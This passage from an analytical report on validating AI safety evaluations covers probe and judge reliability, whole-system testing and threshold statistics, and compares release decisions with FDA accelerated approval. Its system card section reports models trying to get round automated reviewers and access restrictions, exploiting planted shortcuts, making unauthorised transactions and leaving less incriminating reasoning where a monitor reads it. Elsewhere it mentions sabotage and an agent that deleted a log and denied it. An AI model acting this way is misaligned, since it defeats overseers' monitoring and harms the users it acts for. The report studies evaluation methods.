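The researchers generated the extra documents from the first set of questions, with thousands for each question. A rise from 45% to 51% on those questions could mean that the model had become more misaligned, or only that it had learned which answer usually follows such a scenario. On the held-out questions, the extra text about misaligned AI made no difference. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the training didn't produce general misalignment or the test failed to detect it.

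The reduction from 40% to 6% on held-out questions is more informative, because it shows that training on different scenarios changes the test result. But in every question, the model only chooses between two described actions. A model that reliably picks the aligned option might still act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

A test that perfectly identified models deliberately trained to be misaligned might not predict how ordinary models differ from one another, because those differences are probably smaller and may have other causes. A failure to detect the misaligned models would be more useful evidence, as long as the researchers had confirmed the misbehaviour in some other way.

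Other benchmarks have extensive evidence about their internal consistency. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism. The judge's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.84 on a sample of 50 scenarios. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.978 out of a maximum of 1.

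None of these figures shows that a model with a low score will cause more harm. The benchmark may partly measure general ability, since its overall score correlated at 0.72 with an index of capabilities. The judge and the human raters often gave different reasons for similar scores, and they rarely agreed on which of the listed signs of failure had appeared in a response.

Petrova and Burden leave it to future work to compare the scores with incident reports and user complaints. That comparison would be valuable but difficult, because a popular model will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if it is safer. Researchers would need to know how many people use each model and for what.

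### The model or the whole system

Users don't interact with a model alone. A company adds instructions, tools, memory and safety filters, and puts the result in front of particular people. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that claims about deployment therefore need evidence about the whole system. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

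B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it and C is the context, including its users and the people who oversee it. A test of M can't determine B unless S and C are fixed or make no difference.

They illustrate this with two imaginary medical services that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and shows the user its first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The second service may be much safer, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score.

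An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that developers have to test a model and its surrounding software together, because the benefit of the software depends on the model. The researchers gave three models the same instructions to help users check their answers, and collected 180 transcripts across four set-ups. The instructions raised one model's score for helping users do this to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's.

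Deployment Simulation supports the same conclusion, because its largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, even with the same model and users. A test that leaves out the production software could have larger errors.

The argument has limits. Evidence about the model can still be useful for a claim about deployment if the model misbehaves, or behaves well, in every set-up tried. It can also be enough to compare two models that will run in the same software. A test of today's whole system may not apply for long, because a company can change a filter or add a tool without changing the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues want each claim to state the level at which its evidence was collected, but they don't dismiss tests of models.

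Testing the whole system can also lower the estimate of risk. If a model helps with 2% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 95% of those answers, only 0.1% of harmful requests succeed. The 2% figure would apply if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter.

### Models that nobody releases

The fifth step of Deployment Simulation, checking the forecast, happens only if OpenAI releases the model. All the models in the study by Williams and colleagues had passed OpenAI's safety review, so the results can't show how accurate the method would be for a model that looked too dangerous to release, the case where accuracy matters most.

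Suppose a developer tests 20 models, withholds the five with the worst scores and releases the other 15. Two of the released models later cause serious harm, so the developer knows the test missed two harmful models. If all five withheld models would have caused harm, the test caught five of the seven harmful models. If none would have, it caught neither of the two harmful models and kept five harmless ones from users. The developer can't tell which is true from the 15 released models, because their outcomes are the same in both cases.

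Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients go on to have the procedure that establishes whether they are ill. A hospital can reduce it by performing the procedure on a random sample of the rest. A developer could hardly do the same, because it would have to release a random sample of the models it believes to be dangerous.

Withholding models also makes a good test look less predictive. If test scores and later harm are jointly normal with a true correlation of 0.6, and a developer releases only the half of its models that look safer on the test, the expected correlation among the released models is about 0.41. So if a developer acts on a test that works, we should expect a weaker correlation among its released models than among all its models.

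The same difficulty arises when a developer fixes a model instead of withholding it. OpenAI reports that it has used Deployment Simulation to guide fixes and deployment decisions. Suppose a simulation forecasts 200 lies per 100,000 replies, the developer retrains the model, and the released version produces 50 per 100,000. The retraining may have worked, or the original forecast may have been too high. The developer can rerun the simulation on the retrained model and check the new forecast after release, but the first forecast remains untested.

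A limited release provides some data on outcomes at lower risk. However, the first users may be vetted professionals working under close monitoring, and a model that behaves well with them might not behave well with the public. In the formula above, M stays the same, but S and C change.

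## What evidence should each stage supply before a release decision?

A release decision needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "In its first month of public use, the agent will sabotage fewer than one coding task in 1,000" specifies a harm, a unit of analysis, a setting and a limit. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. An analytical study helps establish what the test measured, and a clinical study checks whether that matches the claim.

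The five numbered examples in this section are illustrative. Each one depends on the assumptions stated with it.

### An analytical study

This study measures how much a reading changes when the thing it is supposed to measure has stayed the same.

1. Fix the protocol. For a probe, this covers the training data, layer, tokens, pooling rule and threshold. For a behavioural test, it covers the scenarios, tools, sampling settings, judge and treatment of unreadable verdicts.
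2. Set acceptance limits before collecting any data.
3. Measure the same items under every combination of the conditions that could vary: training seed, wording, layer, random sampling, and the server's batch size and number format. This is a crossed design. Repeat each combination.
4. Estimate how much variance each condition adds, alone and in combination with the others.
5. Change cues that shouldn't matter, such as response length or a tag in the prompt, and check that the reading stays about the same.
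6. Repeat the study, or a smaller version of it, whenever the model, the judge or the surrounding software changes.

Step 3 needs repeats because a single run can't separate random noise from the effect of a particular combination. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how well benchmarks distinguish AI systems, uses three runs for this reason.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used a crossed design to study probes for evaluation awareness. These probes compare a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, with identical tasks inside them, then paired them in all 36 ways and built a probe from each pair for four Qwen2.5 models. Larger models tended to score higher with one pair (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of model size) but lower with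 another (−0.82), although the two pairs differed only in the wording of the "ordinary use" prompt.

Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, so a score from one pair of prompts had a reliability of 0.018. Testing on unlimited items would have raised this only to 0.021, while using unlimited pairs of prompts would have raised it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.80 would take about nine pairs if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only four small models, but the reliability of a single pair was also far below 0.80 in two other model families.

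Two probes built from the same pair of prompts but different items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for probes built from different pairs. A researcher who only repeated the measurement with new items would have missed how much the probe depends on the pair of prompts.

The main source of variance can be quite different in a behavioural test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three judges' verdicts on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but differences in how it affected each judge accounted for another 12.4%. The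 responses were fixed, so these figures exclude variation from sampling new responses or rewording the scenarios.

Messing recommends a small pilot study because nobody can know in advance where the variance lies. In the projections for the safety benchmark, a modest design with three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. A full design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. Ignoring these sources of variance makes a result look too precise. In Messing's examples on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

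*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a design for separating the effect of a judge's instructions from the effect of its random sampling. In this design, the judge scores 210 fixed responses under three paraphrases of the instructions.

**Example 1: how to spend 20 runs.** Suppose a pilot finds that 60% of the variance in a test's scores comes from real differences between model versions, 20% from wording and 20% from sampling. One reading then has a reliability of 0.60. With *k* wordings and *n* samples of each, the reliability of the average is

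0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20/*k* + 0.20/(*kn*))

Four wordings with five samples each give 0.60/0.66, or about 0.91. Using all 20 runs on one wording gives only 0.74, while 20 wordings with one sample each give 0.97. These figures assume the errors are independent and that the evaluator drew the wordings at random from those that matter. If the test must show whether a model is below a release limit, the 20% for wording must also include variation from wordings that raise every model's score equally. These wordings don't affect the ranking, but they could push a model over the limit.

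Written descriptions often don't fully specify a protocol. Noël wrote 12 implementations of a published probe method, all consistent with its description. They differed in details such as which layers to search and how to treat blank tokens. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source, so a developer should keep the exact code with the result.

To check whether a probe relies on irrelevant cues, an evaluator can build a comparison probe without the relevant information and measure how well it does. Noël took a published set of prompts for an evaluation-awareness probe and randomly switched the labels that defined what the probe should detect. The resulting probes had average scores between 70% and 116% of the published scores. These scores were high partly because the measure takes the best result over many layers and ignores its sign, so even a random direction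 does better than chance. The test set was also easy to separate by surface features, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

Acceptance limits should depend on the decision. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, and expects a rate of about 0.6%. A change of wording that moves the rate by half a percentage point is then too much, because it could push the rate above 1%. The same change would hardly matter in a research comparison between rates of 5% and 40%. The limits also have to cover accuracy, which an evaluator can test with known cases, such as transcripts in which an agent deleted a log file and then denied it.

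Known cases are especially important after an update, because they help show whether alarms fell due to better behaviour or a failing instrument.

### A clinical study

Once the instrument passes the analytical study, a clinical study can test whether its readings predict harm.

1. Define the harmful outcome, the unit of analysis, and who will decide whether the outcome occurred.
2. Lock the model version, layer, judge and threshold. Set the threshold on cases that play no part in training or in the final test.
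3. Choose a baseline. For a probe, this could be a monitor that reads only the text. For a behavioural test, it could be a forecast that the new model will behave like the previous one.
4. Register the forecast before anyone sees the outcomes.
5. Have people who don't know the test scores label the outcomes. They should examine a sample of cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did.
6. Report detections, false alarms and calibration, both overall and for subgroups. A forecast is well calibrated if events given a probability of 2% happen about 2% of the time.

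Gao's further precautions with the agent probes discussed earlier included recording digital fingerprints of the models and thresholds before the test, running the test only once, and keeping failed runs in the records.

**Example 2: setting a threshold.** Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a probe will flag no more than 5% of harmless tasks. The developer collects scores from *m* harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest one. This goes wrong only if all *m* tasks happen to come from the lower-scoring 95% of harmless tasks, which has a probability of 0.95^*m*. For that probability to be at most 0.05,

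*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

so the developer needs at least 59 tasks. A 1% limit would take 299. The tasks must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment, so 59 versions of one task won't do. And 59 is only the minimum for setting a threshold at all. With 93 tasks, the developer could use the second-highest score instead.

**Example 3: from steps to tasks.** Suppose a probe checks an agent at every step and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten steps and 64% over 20. But steps in the same task usually aren't independent. The rate for ten-step tasks could be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task sets it off more than once. The developer can avoid guessing by recording the highest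 score in each harmless task and using those scores to set the threshold. Gao did this with repeated attempts at the same task.

**Example 4: how many alarms are true.** Suppose one task in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 72% of harmful tasks and flags 1.8% of harmless ones. The probe's two rates are close to those of Gao's refusal probe, and a probe for actual harm could do much worse. Out of 100,000 tasks, 100 are harmful. The probe flags 72 of them and about 1,798 harmless tasks, so only about 4% of its alarms are true. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, 98% of its alarms would be true.

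Finding the 28 harmful tasks that the probe missed would take a lot of reviewing, because a random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 98,000 tasks that raised no alarm would contain fewer than one harmful task on average. Reviewers can take more of their sample from tasks that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to compensate. This helps only if the missed tasks tend to score higher than the harmless ones.

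**Example 5: no harm observed.** Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent tasks and does no harm in any of them. If the true rate of harm were *r*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit. When no events are observed, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The limit assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of deployment, that they are independent, and that the evaluator would have noticed any harm. If the 3,000 tasks were really 150 scenarios run 20 times each, the limit could be as high as about 2%. Even a limit of 0.1% would allow up to 1,000 harmful tasks in a million.

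Overall figures can also hide a problem that affects one group. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% budget was 2.7% overall but 14% on the Slack tasks. There were only two false alarms, so the difference could be due to chance, but a company whose users mostly worked in Slack would want to know whether it was.

### How the use changes the evidence

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group calls a measure "fit-for-purpose" if it has been validated well enough for the proposed use. The table applies this standard to three uses of a probe or behavioural test.

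| Use | Analytical evidence | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research signal, such as choosing which transcripts to study | The pattern appears again on a repeat, and obvious cues don't explain it | None, as long as the researcher makes no claim about deployment |
| Trigger for human review | The threshold keeps false alarms within the limit across wordings and server settings | The share of harm caught and the share of alarms that are true, at realistic rates of harm |
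| Grounds for release | A full crossed study of the exact version and software that users will get | Forecasts checked on earlier releases, and an upper limit on harm that allows for missed cases |

The probe in Example 4 might be useful for triggering review even though 96% of its alarms are false. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, 1,870 alarms take about 312 hours, or a little over four hours for every harmful task found. That could be well worth it to catch sabotage of a hospital's software, but probably not to catch rude replies.

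A release decision relies mainly on the absence of harm, so the share of harm that the probe misses matters more than the number of false alarms. Suppose reviewers check every alarm from 3,000 independent tasks and confirm no harm. If the probe catches every harmful task, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.10%. If it catches only 72% of them, the limit rises to 0.14%. If nobody knows how often the probe catches this kind of harm, the developer can't calculate a limit.

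Stopping a release requires less validation than approving one, because a confirmed case of sabotage counts against the model even if nobody has validated the probe that found it.

### What recent system cards report

A system card is a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the rates of unwanted behaviour in five of the tests.

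| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking a planted shortcut during very hard hacking problems | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causing unintended outcomes at work, such as unauthorised transactions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

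Most of these differences are too large to plausibly be sampling noise, so the tests are good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in these scenarios. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model is less likely to have learned the right answers in training.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave after release. OpenAI states that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings. For example, the test with the planted shortcut covered only two planted services and deliberately used the hardest problems. A reader would need the number of independent scenarios to turn a result of 0% into an upper limit on the failure rate, as in Example 5. That limit would apply only to scenarios of the kind tested.

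OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This comes closer to clinical evidence because the tasks were real work. OpenAI limits the context of use, describing the result as an additional signal about internal risk rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users.

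The main difficulty is that the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The judge could therefore have flagged Astra less often partly because it missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often and the judge caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour, it would have to catch only 38% of Astra's to produce the whole reduction. A drop that large seems unlikely, and OpenAI found evasion mostly when it had told the model to evade monitors. Astra also did better in the workplace tests, which are scored on the agent's actions. The size of the improvement remains uncertain, but testing the judge on known cases of misbehaviour by each model would help to settle it.

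The tests also changed after release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores because of a misconfigured test and said it had updated some alignment tests. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. These disclosures are useful and show why each score should be reported with its exact protocol and version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for a different kind of evidence. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even when only OpenAI staff use the model. A single demonstration can establish a capability, such as finding and exploiting an unknown security flaw, but it can't establish that the model won't misuse that capability. A claim about the model's behaviour therefore needs much more clinical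 evidence.

Anthropic has relied partly on comparison with an earlier model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a reasonable way to avoid starting from nothing with every model, but the conclusion depends on the evidence for Fable 5 and on the tests working equally well on both models. Incidents outside the planned tests can also weaken such a judgement. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

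*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises the related concern that an earlier model's evaluators were largely models from its own family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The critique also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning the model doesn't write down. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

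### Harms too rare to count

A developer can't carry out the full clinical study for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no positive cases to count. Waiting for some would mean allowing the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Even showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one task in a million would take about three million independent tasks without an event. A developer therefore shouldn't describe a test for these harms as clinically validated. Partial substitutes exist, but each depends on an assumption that the developer can't fully check.

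**Simulated deployment** can forecast fairly common misbehaviour before release. A developer who uses it as evidence about catastrophe has to assume that a model with fewer ordinary failures is also less likely to fail catastrophically.

**Staged release** lets developers observe real outcomes while the model has few users. If the first 3,000 independent tasks cause no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 0.1%. A next stage of 300,000 tasks could therefore still include up to about 300 harmful ones. Developers can use this calculation to decide how large each stage should be. Staging works best for harm that people notice quickly and can undo. It would give little protection against a model that behaved well until it had wider access.

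**Deliberately misaligned models** provide the positive cases that deployment lacks. Suppose researchers train ten such models by different methods, mix them with ordinary models, and ask evaluators who don't know which is which to find them. If the evaluators catch all ten, the lower 95% confidence limit on the detection rate is 74%, because a test that caught 74% of such models would still catch all ten about 5% of the time. Running more prompts on the same models wouldn't raise this limit much, since the sample would still be ten models. The result applies only to models that resemble these ten, and a model that became misaligned by accident may not resemble them.

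**Surrogate outcomes** are milder or earlier events that stand in for the harm. For example, OpenAI calls deception of users a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes three levels of surrogate endpoint. A candidate is under evaluation. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong mechanistic or epidemiological rationale but not enough clinical data. A validated surrogate also has clinical data showing that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. On this scale, deception of users is probably a candidate.

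To move up the scale, a surrogate needs more evidence than a correlation with the outcome. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence from international drug guidelines: a biologically plausible connection, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. HDL cholesterol had the second kind, but trials did not supply the third. For an AI model, the third kind would require showing that training which reduces small deceptions also reduces serious sabotage. If serious sabotage never occurs, researchers can't test this directly, but they could test whether the training also reduces intermediate harms, such as unauthorised access to data.

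Drug regulators sometimes approve a treatment before this evidence is complete. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, for drugs that treat serious diseases. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* explains that the agency can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. Patients get the drug sooner, but its benefit is less certain, and the company usually has to confirm it afterwards. In 2023, the FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. The FDA granted full approval once confirmatory data were available, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*.

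According to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, the label of a drug given accelerated approval has to state that clinical benefit has not been established, and the FDA may remove the drug from the market if the confirmatory trial fails. An AI developer could similarly publish which harms its evidence doesn't cover, name the outcome it will measure after release, and commit to restricting the model if the follow-up is late or unfavourable.

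Accelerated approval also shows how follow-up can go wrong. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. For 23 (61%), every confirmatory trial again used surrogate endpoints. The AI equivalent would be to confirm a behavioural test by running the same judge on live conversations. The median deadline for finishing the trials was 49 months, and Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) note in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* that some trials run late. A four-year follow-up would be of little use for an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

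The comparison with medicine is weakest on who bears the risk. Patients who take a drug under accelerated approval have a serious disease and may benefit from the drug themselves. A model that helps with a cyberattack can harm people who never used it. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, whereas a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public. Both differences are reasons to ask for stronger evidence before release than accelerated approval requires.

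### Whether acting on the result helps

A test can predict harm accurately and still not reduce it. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that when an AI system judges people, such as job applicants, accurate predictions don't show that using the scores to allocate opportunities will improve outcomes, because outcomes also depend on how people and institutions respond. Monitors have the same limitation. Gao cites work showing that acting on warnings from a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an agent succeed less often.

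In Example 4, blocking every flagged task would stop 72 harmful tasks and interrupt 1,798 harmless ones, or about 25 interruptions for each harmful task stopped. If half the people whose harmful tasks were blocked rephrased their requests and succeeded, the detection rate would still be 72%, but the policy would prevent only 36 harmful tasks, with about 50 interruptions for each.

A randomised trial could measure the effect directly. For moderate harms, a company might randomly assign accounts to two groups, sending alarms to human reviewers in one and automatically blocking flagged tasks in the other. An independent team would compare the harm and disruption in the two groups. Randomising accounts is better than randomising conversations, because someone whose request fails in one conversation can try again in the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*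 (2026), which concerns trials of how AI affects people's performance, recommends keeping the model version fixed. An update during the trial could change the results. For severe harms, it would be unethical to leave a group unprotected, but a company could still compare two forms of protection.

Developers make too few release decisions to randomise them, so the utility of withholding a model is harder to measure. That utility depends partly on what people would use instead. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra would have met a 5% limit on unintended outcomes but Sol would not, and neither would have met a 2% limit. If Sol was already in use, withholding Astra under the stricter limit would have left users with the model that did worse. But Astra is much more capable of cyberattacks, so its failures could do more damage even though they are rarer. To decide whether release would reduce harm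 overall, the developer would also need to estimate how severe the failures would be and how well the safeguards would contain them.
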